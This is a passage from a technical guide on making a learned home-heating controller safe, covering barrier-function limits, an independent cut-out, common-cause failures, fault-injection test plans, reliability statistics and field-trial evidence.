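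h = 26 − T

The barrier condition requires

dh/dt + α · h ≥ 0

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, h is large and the room may warm quickly. At the limit, h is zero, so the room may not warm at all. With α = 1 per hour, the room may approach the ceiling by at most one degree per hour when it is one degree away and by half a degree per hour when it is half a degree away.

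In the original house, dT/dt = (q − 0.2 · T) / 2, where q is the heater's power. Putting this into the condition and solving for q gives

q ≤ 0.2 · T + 2 · (26 − T)

| Room temperature | Most heat allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 21 °C | 14.2 kW, so the full 8 kW passes |
| 24 °C | 8.8 kW, so the full 8 kW passes |
| 25 °C | 7.0 kW |
| 25.5 °C | 6.1 kW |
| 26 °C | 5.2 kW, exactly what the room loses |

The enforcer then clips the heater's power to this value. This is the same as clipping a setpoint, except that the limit changes with the room's temperature. The enforcer also has to control the heater directly instead of sending a setpoint. An on/off heater can deliver an average of 5.2 kW by running for 65% of each five-minute step. The room warms by nearly 0.08 °C during that part of the step, so the engineer should use 25.9 °C in the formula instead of 26 °C.

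For a controller that acts in steps, Stolz and colleagues use a version without the derivative, which requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − γ) times its present value. With γ = 1/12, a room at 25 °C may warm by at most 0.083 °C in five minutes. Full heating would warm it by 0.125 °C, and cutting the power to 7 kW reduces this to the permitted amount, as in the table.

The calculation depends on the heat loss. Suppose the owners insulate the house, halving the loss to 0.1 kW per degree, and nobody updates the formula. At 26 °C the enforcer still allows 5.2 kW, but the room now loses only 2.6 kW. If the controller keeps asking for full power, the room settles at about 27.4 °C, even though the enforcer has followed its formula at every step. Hobbs and colleagues warn in general terms that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the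 model. An engineer can guard against this by using the lowest plausible heat loss in the formula, but the room will then heat more slowly near the limit.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) points out that finding a suitable h can also be difficult. Using the distance to the temperature ceiling as h fails for the brick stove, because changing the power of the elements changes the stove's temperature first and affects the room only later. As a result, q drops out of the condition and the enforcer has nothing to adjust. A limit on the stove itself, h = 52 − H, solves the problem. This is Isasa and colleagues' heating bound without the allowance for the five-minute delay.

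None of the three designs handles fault B if it reads the faulty sensor. At a reading of 6 °C, the barrier formula allows 41.2 kW, five times what the heater can deliver.

### A certificate for a simulated building

An engineer can try to prove that a learned controller keeps the rooms within limits on its own, instead of correcting its commands. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, attempted this for a simulation of eight houses in Morocco, which they treated as eight zones with a comfort range of 20 to 26 °C. They report a certified safety margin of 2.003 °C.

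The argument starts from records of a simulated year, each containing a state of the building and the temperatures ten minutes later. For a state without a record, it uses the nearest record to bound how much the next temperatures could differ from the recorded ones. This bound, 0.997 °C, combines the distance between the two states with estimates of how strongly temperatures, weather, commands and disturbances affect the next step. If every recorded temperature lies at least 0.997 °C inside the comfort range, every state close enough to a record also leads to a temperature inside the range.

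The margin of about two degrees is half the width of the range, 3 degrees, minus 0.997. The uncertainty could grow by that much before no temperature would satisfy the test. The margin doesn't mean that the rooms stay two degrees away from the limits.

The certificate has several weaknesses. The test requires recorded temperatures between about 21 and 25 °C, but Ziadi and colleagues report only that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C. They estimated the sensitivities from data, so they would miss a stronger reaction that never occurred in the records. They also measured how close the records lie to one another, which does not establish how close an arbitrary state lies to a record. Finally, the certificate covers a version of the controller that they retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort, not the version in their main comparison, which had at least one zone outside the comfort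 range in 15.4% of time steps.

Like the barrier formula, this kind of certificate stops being valid when the building changes. Stolz and colleagues propose connecting an enforcer to the engineers' other models of the system, so that a recorded change updates its assumptions automatically. If the owners entered the new insulation in the house's records, the program would replace 0.2 with 0.1 in the barrier formula. They tested this only on their simulated vehicle. It also depends on somebody recording the change, so it would miss worn window seals or a partly blocked heater that nobody had recorded.

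### A cut-out with its own sensor

The remaining option is the separate cut-out, which in its simplest form is a temperature switch wired into the heater's power supply. It has no software and no connection to the controller, the enforcer or the thermostat, so the false reading of 6 °C doesn't affect it. It also needs no model of the house. If it opens at 27 °C, it stops the heater 3.8 hours after fault B begins.

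What happens after the cut-out opens depends on how it resets. Hobbs and colleagues call a safeguard latched if it stays in control until a separate condition releases it, and unlatched if it gives up control as soon as the danger has passed. A cut-out that stays open until a person resets it would leave the house without heat, and the room would fall below 16 °C in a little over five hours. One that closes at 25 °C would keep the room between 25 and 27 °C, with the heater off for about 45 minutes and on for about an hour and a half in each cycle. The second is better for an occupied house in winter.

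Setting the cut-out to 27 °C leaves a degree between it and the setpoint ceiling. In fault A, clipping already holds the room at 26 °C through the working thermostat, so a cut-out set to 26 °C might open needlessly. People may disable a safety system that intervenes when it doesn't need to. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes over to prevent a crash into the ground. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Occupants who wake up in a cold house after a needless intervention may likewise bypass the cut-out. In the house with the brick stove, a room cut-out would again act too late, so the switch belongs on the stove.

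The benefit of a cut-out depends on its independence. Suppose that in one winter in 100 the thermostat fails in a way that keeps the heater on, and that the cut-out would fail to open in one case in 100. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, both happen together in one winter in 10,000. Now suppose that 5% of the thermostat's failures have a cause that also disables the cut-out. The chance of losing both rises to

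0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0006

or about one winter in 1,700. The shared causes account for most of that figure, so buying a cut-out that is ten times more reliable would barely improve it.

Fault B is a common-cause failure, since one sensor gives both the controller and the thermostat a wrong reading. A cut-out that used the same sensor would add no protection against this fault. A program on the same computer that sent the thermostat a command to stop could not turn off the heating if the thermostat's switch contacts had stuck together. The cut-out therefore needs its own sensor and its own switch in the supply. It should also be mounted where the same draught or curtain cannot affect both sensors. If it contains software, it should not share a configuration file with the enforcer, because a ceiling entered in the wrong unit could disable both.

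An independent safeguard can also do harm if its information is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking for missing signals, implausible values and sensors that have failed or stopped updating. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. In the house, a cut-out whose sensor reads ten degrees too high would keep the heating off when the room is at 17 °C.

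The computer in the house can watch for both kinds of failure, without being able to override the cut-out, by monitoring whether the thermostat is calling for heat and whether the heater is drawing power. If the thermostat calls for heat and the heater draws no power for more than ten minutes, either the cut-out has opened or the heater has broken down, and the computer should alert a person. Without this alert, the cut-out could hide fault B as clipping hides fault A, and the room could move between 25 and 27 °C for weeks while the thermostat reads 6 °C.

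## Testing the safeguard and judging the evidence

If 310 commands in a million exceed the ceiling in the example house, as assumed earlier, the enforcer corrects only about three a month, and the cut-out may not trip for years. A developer who only watches the system therefore learns little about either, so the tests have to create faults on purpose, a method called fault injection.

Someone else should be able to repeat each test exactly. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing AI systems that act in physical surroundings, describes an injected fault by its class, the operation that produces it, the operation's settings and the random seeds, which make a computer's random choices repeatable. For a drifting sensor, the developer of the house could write "sensor fault; subtract a growing amount; 0.01 °C per step up to 3 °C; seed 7". *EAST* then checks the run against written safety rules.

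### A test plan for the house

Each test below starts with the room and the setpoint at 21 °C unless the row gives other values. The plan is for a house with the checks on readings, the fixed schedule and the cut-out, but not the simpler model that works without the room temperature.

| Fault injected | Expected response | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor sticks at 18 °C on a cold morning while the room warms | The cumulative sum raises an alarm, and the program uses the thermostat's reading | Alarm within 20 minutes; setpoint back at 21 °C when the room gets there |
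| Sensor reads 3 °C too low from start-up | The comparison with the thermostat raises an alarm, and the program uses the thermostat's reading | Alarm at the first step; room within 0.5 °C of 21 °C |
| Sensor drifts down by 0.01 °C per step | The cumulative sum raises an alarm | Alarm within 6 hours; room at most 0.5 °C too warm |
| Controller sends 69.8 labelled as Celsius; somebody enters a ceiling of 78.8 | The enforcer drops the command and rejects the new ceiling | Thermostat keeps 21 °C; ceiling stays at 26 °C |
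| Controller sends "not a number", once as a number and once as text | The enforcer drops both | Thermostat keeps 21 °C; two "unreadable" entries in the log |
| Internet connection fails for 3 hours when the setpoint is 24 °C | The thermostat keeps 24 °C for 90 minutes, then gets 21 °C from the schedule | Change after 90 to 95 minutes; a person receives an alert during the outage |
| A command of 24 °C arrives 90 minutes late | The enforcer drops it because its reading is too old | Thermostat keeps 21 °C; "no current command" in the log |
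| Controller and thermostat both read 6 °C | The checks raise an alarm, and the program controls the heater by time; if that fails, the cut-out opens | Alarm at the first step; with all software protection off, the heater stops at 27 °C |
| Enforcer loses power while the controller commands 31 °C and the occupants' ceiling is 24 °C | The enforcer reloads 24 °C and reads the thermostat's setpoint before it acts | No setpoint above 24 °C before, during or after the restart |
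| No fault: the family returns to a house at 6 °C | The thermostat confirms the reading, and the enforcer sends 26 °C | Heater runs without a break until the room reaches 18 °C |

The test in the last row checks whether the safeguard itself causes harm, because a system that rejected every surprising reading could pass the other nine tests and still leave a family in a cold house.

A test can miss a fault in one layer if another layer stops the error first. If the checks reject a reading of 6 °C, the controller never commands 31 °C, and the enforcer has nothing to correct. The developer should repeat the test with the checks off and confirm that the thermostat receives 26 °C. The cut-out also needs its own test. Heating the house to 27 °C takes almost four hours, but a person can warm the cut-out's sensor with a hairdryer in a minute. This tests the sensor and the switch, but not whether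 the sensor is well placed.

Testing a lost connection often reveals that the system sends its alert over that same connection, so the alert can't arrive. The house needs another route for alerts, such as a mobile network, or a remote service that detects when the house stops reporting.

### From unit tests to live control

The quickest tests come first, and the occupants are exposed to mistakes only at the end. A unit test calls one small part of a program with chosen inputs. For the enforcer, useful inputs are commands at or just beyond its limits. It should pass 5 and 26 °C unchanged, turn 26.1 and 35 °C into 26 °C, and drop 4.9 and 35.1 °C. These tests take less than a second, so the developer can repeat them after every change. They can't detect a phone app that bypasses the enforcer by writing directly to the thermostat.

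Next, the developer replays recorded readings through the whole program. A winter of 150 days contains 43,200 steps, with real open windows, visitors and measurement noise, so a replay gives a good estimate of false alarms. But the recorded temperature stays the same even if the new controller sets the target to 24 °C where the old one set it to 21 °C, so any comfort or energy figure from a replay is nearly worthless.

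A simulated room does respond to the controller's commands. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for groups of buildings that share solar power, batteries and car chargers. It can inject failures into measurements, forecasts, commands and equipment. A measurement can go missing or become noisy, biased or stuck, and a command can arrive late or not at all. A false measurement changes only what the controller receives, while the simulated building continues from its true state. In one example, a meter reading goes missing for four steps, and later four battery commands are lost. The simulator marks missing readings to distinguish them from real zeros.

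Simulation tests can have a common-cause failure if the simulated house and the prediction check use the same heat equation. Any mistake in the equation then affects both, so the check will look perfect even if the equation is wrong. Because the heat loss of a real house is uncertain, the developer should also simulate houses that lose half and twice as much heat as the check assumes.

In the fourth stage, the learned controller runs alongside the old one. It receives live readings and the enforcer checks its commands, but the thermostat still follows the old schedule. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar start for digital twins, which are simulations connected to a particular building's data. The twin only monitors at first, and later suggests setpoints that the building's ordinary control loops apply.

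In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) moved a learned controller from simulation into an occupied house. They had to retrain it because two of the readings it had used in simulation were unavailable there. Indoor humidity also differed from the simulation because people showered and left the bathroom door open. Running a learned controller alongside the old one can reveal such problems before they affect anyone.

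Other problems appeared only once commands had to reach the equipment. The relays that operated the heating valves sometimes lost their Wi-Fi connection, partly because such relays usually sit in a metal box in the wall. When a valve missed a command, the next one came 30 minutes later. Occupants who felt no quick change from the slow underfloor heating repeatedly adjusted the settings, which made it hard to separate their effect from the controller's. The controller kept the rooms within their comfort limits, but the trial took place in mild weather at the end of winter and included no live comparison with an ordinary controller.

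These are reasons to limit live control, the last stage. For the first few weeks, the developer of the example house could lower the ceiling to 24 °C, the highest command the controller normally needs, and give the occupants a switch that restores the old schedule. Someone should then repeat the tests on real equipment, unplugging the router and cutting the enforcer's power with a person at home to watch.

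### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it in the house | What it misses on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations that reached the equipment | Steps at which the thermostat's own setpoint is above 26 °C | Every problem at or below 26 °C |
| Interventions | Commands that the enforcer changed | Whether the controller was wrong or the ceiling too low |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of an injected fault to the first alarm | Faults that no check detects |
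| False alarms | Alarms per month while a separate thermometer agrees with the reading | Missed faults |
| Time in fallback | Share of steps at which the learned controller did not choose the setpoint from its own sensor | Whether the fallback worked well |
| Comfort | Hours outside the occupants' range, multiplied by the degrees outside it | The cost of staying inside it |
| Energy | Consumption compared with days of similar weather | Savings that come from colder rooms |

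A month can have zero violations for very different reasons. If the controller commands 31 °C at every step, the enforcer changes all 8,640 commands in 30 days, and the thermostat never holds more than 26 °C. A low violation count with many interventions means that the enforcer, rather than the controller, is keeping the house within the limit. If the house runs on its fixed schedule all month, violations and interventions are both zero, but the learned controller never ran. A ceiling entered in the wrong unit also leaves both at zero in the enforcer's own log, so the violation count has to come from the thermostat.

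Fonseca and colleagues keep requests separate from results for the same reason. In one of their examples, a car charger requests 7.2 kW from a line with 3 kW of spare capacity. The simulator supplies 3 kW and records the other 4.2 kW as rejected. It records an actual violation only if the building remains over its limit after every possible reduction.

Averages can hide failures as well. If the thermostat holds 31 °C for one of the twelve steps in an hour and 21 °C for the other eleven, the hourly average is 21.8 °C. If nine injected faults raise an alarm immediately and a tenth never does, the average detection time for those nine is zero, so the results need to list undetected faults separately.

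Energy use is difficult to compare between controllers because no two days have the same weather. Luo and colleagues switched controllers every day in their chiller trials, but Manjavacas and colleagues decided against this because an underfloor system still holds heat from the previous controller's operation. Ali and colleagues' system includes a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the learned controller, so the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

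### A month without a violation

Suppose the house runs for 30 days, or 8,640 steps, and no setpoint above 26 °C reaches the thermostat. Let p be the probability of a violation at any one step. If the steps are independent, the probability of a clean month is (1 − p)^8640. The highest p that would still produce a clean month 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^8640 = 0.05

so p is about 3 / 8640, or 0.035%. At that rate the house would average three violations a month. With 95% confidence, the clean month rules out higher rates than this, but not lower ones. Ruling out an average of more than one violation a year would take about three years without any.

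However, the steps are not independent. A single fault, such as a sensor stuck at 6 °C, makes the controller exceed the ceiling 288 times a day, and if the enforcer has crashed and is being bypassed, all of those commands get through. It is more realistic to treat whole days as independent. After thirty clean days, the probability that any given day is bad could still be as high as 9.5%. That is again about three a month, but each bad day could contain 288 violations.

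*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) accepts that treating tests as independent can be reasonable when a system is needed only rarely and both the software and its surroundings return to their starting state between uses. A heated house doesn't return to its starting state within five minutes. The paper warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

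More clean months do not necessarily solve this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses an assessor who thinks the tests might be positively correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely. To be cautious, it assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. Confidence in a low failure rate then grows at first as successes accumulate but eventually falls, because strongly correlated tests would also produce a long unbroken run. A thousand mild nights in a row provide much less evidence about a hard frost than their number suggests.

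The evidence about the enforcer itself is weaker still, since it has to act only when a command exceeds the ceiling. If that happened three times in the month and the enforcer corrected all three commands, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, because

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

Fault injection provides evidence faster. After 299 independent corrections without a failure, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. But the enforcer is a fixed program that returns the same answer to the same input, so 299 tests at 31 °C amount to one test. Random numbers between 26 and 35 would vary the input but never include "not a number". The tests have to differ in the ways that real faults differ, and a list of known faults helps more with that than a large number of tests.

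### The Indiana trial

Live evidence from homes is scarce. Before their month-long trial in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues knew of published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaling 43 days. Their trial compared the learned controller with model predictive control, which also plans a day ahead but uses a heat model that engineers fitted beforehand and then left unchanged. Each controller ran for about a month in the same occupied house, and the ban on setpoints below 17 °C applied to both. The occupants wanted 20 °C by day and 18 °C from midnight to 6:00.

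| | Ordinary control | Model predictive control | Learned controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days in the analysis | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor temperature as well (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
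| Predicted share of dissatisfied people | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Both controllers saved energy, but the intervals are wide, and neither comparison shows a significant difference. Much of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler. Excluding the savings from cooler rooms, its saving falls from 20.9% to 8.0%, slightly below that of model predictive control. The share of dissatisfied people is estimated from the indoor temperature, with clothing and activity held constant. Practitioners usually accept a share of up to 10%.

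The learned controller ran in early 2025 and the other two in the winter of 2022–23, so weather and habits may have differed in ways the adjustment doesn't capture. The analysis also leaves out days with less than 20 hours of operation or with communication problems, so the savings apply only to days when the system worked, not to the whole period when people relied on it.

The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold before it adapted. The other two came on 13 February, when it was −11 °C outdoors, and 15 February, when it was 0 °C. Both times the setpoint and the room were at 18 °C, which was the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour and one degree above the lower limit.

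The limit held, but people were still cold. A floor of 17 °C cannot prevent a complaint at 18 °C, and raising the floor to 18 °C would not have prevented the two later complaints. Such a limit excludes the worst commands, but comfort above the limit still depends on the controller. Mulayim and colleagues also do not report how often the floor changed a setpoint. If the learned controller never output a setpoint below 17 °C, the trial did not test the floor.

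Failed connections caused more trouble than forbidden setpoints. A student needed half a day to two days to restore the system after each of the five interruptions. Mulayim and colleagues also report that Wang and Dong (2024), who compared advanced controllers in a commercial test building, often traced failures to operational problems such as communication errors rather than to the control algorithms. Testing should therefore cover lost connections and delayed commands at least as thoroughly as unusual sensor faults.

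If the log records a lost command as carried out, a controller that keeps learning can train on false data, as it can with a clipped command. Mulayim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using a step for training.

### Generating damaging faults automatically

A manually written test plan contains only the faults its writer thought of. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAVAGE, a program that searches for the plausible training-data errors that do the most damage. They argue that real errors follow patterns. In 398 public census tables, for 91% of the columns with missing values, the other columns predicted which values were missing with an F1 score above 0.9.

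SAVAGE runs two searches, one inside the other. The outer search selects the columns that determine where errors occur. It starts with single columns, keeps the most damaging choices and adds another column to each. The inner search tunes the numbers, such as the range of values affected and the probability of an error. For every candidate, the program corrupts the data, retrains the model and measures how badly it performs. SAVAGE doesn't need access to the model's internals, and users can cap the share of corrupted rows or exclude patterns they consider unrealistic.

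A model trained on clean diabetes records reached an F1 score of 0.95. When 10% of the rows had missing values, hand-written error patterns from earlier research lowered the score to 0.88, and the pattern that SAVAGE found lowered it to 0.81. When 30% of the rows had missing values, the scores were 0.87 and 0.36. SAVAGE's pattern removed values for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, so the model rarely saw complete records of such cases.

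SAVAGE also broke the guarantee of conformal prediction, a method that can set an alarm threshold with a known miss rate. After SAVAGE removed about a fifth of the values in one column, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91.7% of the time. For a target of 80%, the result was 70.8%.

These experiments corrupted stored tables, not live readings, so they apply most directly to a heating controller that continues to learn. Suppose commands get lost mainly in the evening, when the family's devices crowd the Wi-Fi, but the log records them as carried out. The controller may then learn that heating has little effect in the evening, which it would not learn if the losses were spread randomly across the day.

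For live readings, a developer could keep the two searches and write new patterns, such as "when the outdoor temperature is between a and b, lower the reading by c". A sensor on a poorly insulated outside wall might behave like this. The developer would measure damage by how far the room overheats. Each candidate then needs a full simulation, because a false reading changes the heating, which changes later readings.

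The order of the errors also matters much more than it does in a table. In the example house, 14 false readings, or 5% of a day's total, do almost no harm when they are scattered through the day. If they occur in a row, they keep the heater on for 70 minutes and warm the room from 21 to 23.1 °C, even with the ceiling in force.

Control engineers already have a search of this kind, called falsification. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes it. Falsification calculates a run's robustness, which is how far the run stays from breaking a rule, then changes the input signals to lower that value until it becomes negative. For the rule "the room never exceeds 23 °C", robustness is 23 minus the highest room temperature, so fault C scores −1. FalsifyAI, a method for systems with neural networks, also steers the search towards behaviour that earlier tests have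 not covered.

Searching for a setpoint above 26 °C is worth doing once, since finding one means the enforcer has a bug. After that, a more useful search is for the fault that overheats the room most without raising an alarm. Suppose the cumulative sum uses the looser allowance of 0.02 °C, which suits an inexact heat model. A sensor that drifts down by 0.004 °C per step until it reads 1.9 °C too low then passes every check. The drift takes about 40 hours and leaves the room about 1 °C too warm. If the thermostat reads the same drifting sensor, comparing the two no longer helps, and a slightly larger drift can leave the room more than 2 °C too warm without an alarm. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to improve the heat model or add another sensor, because lowering the ceiling would not change either result.
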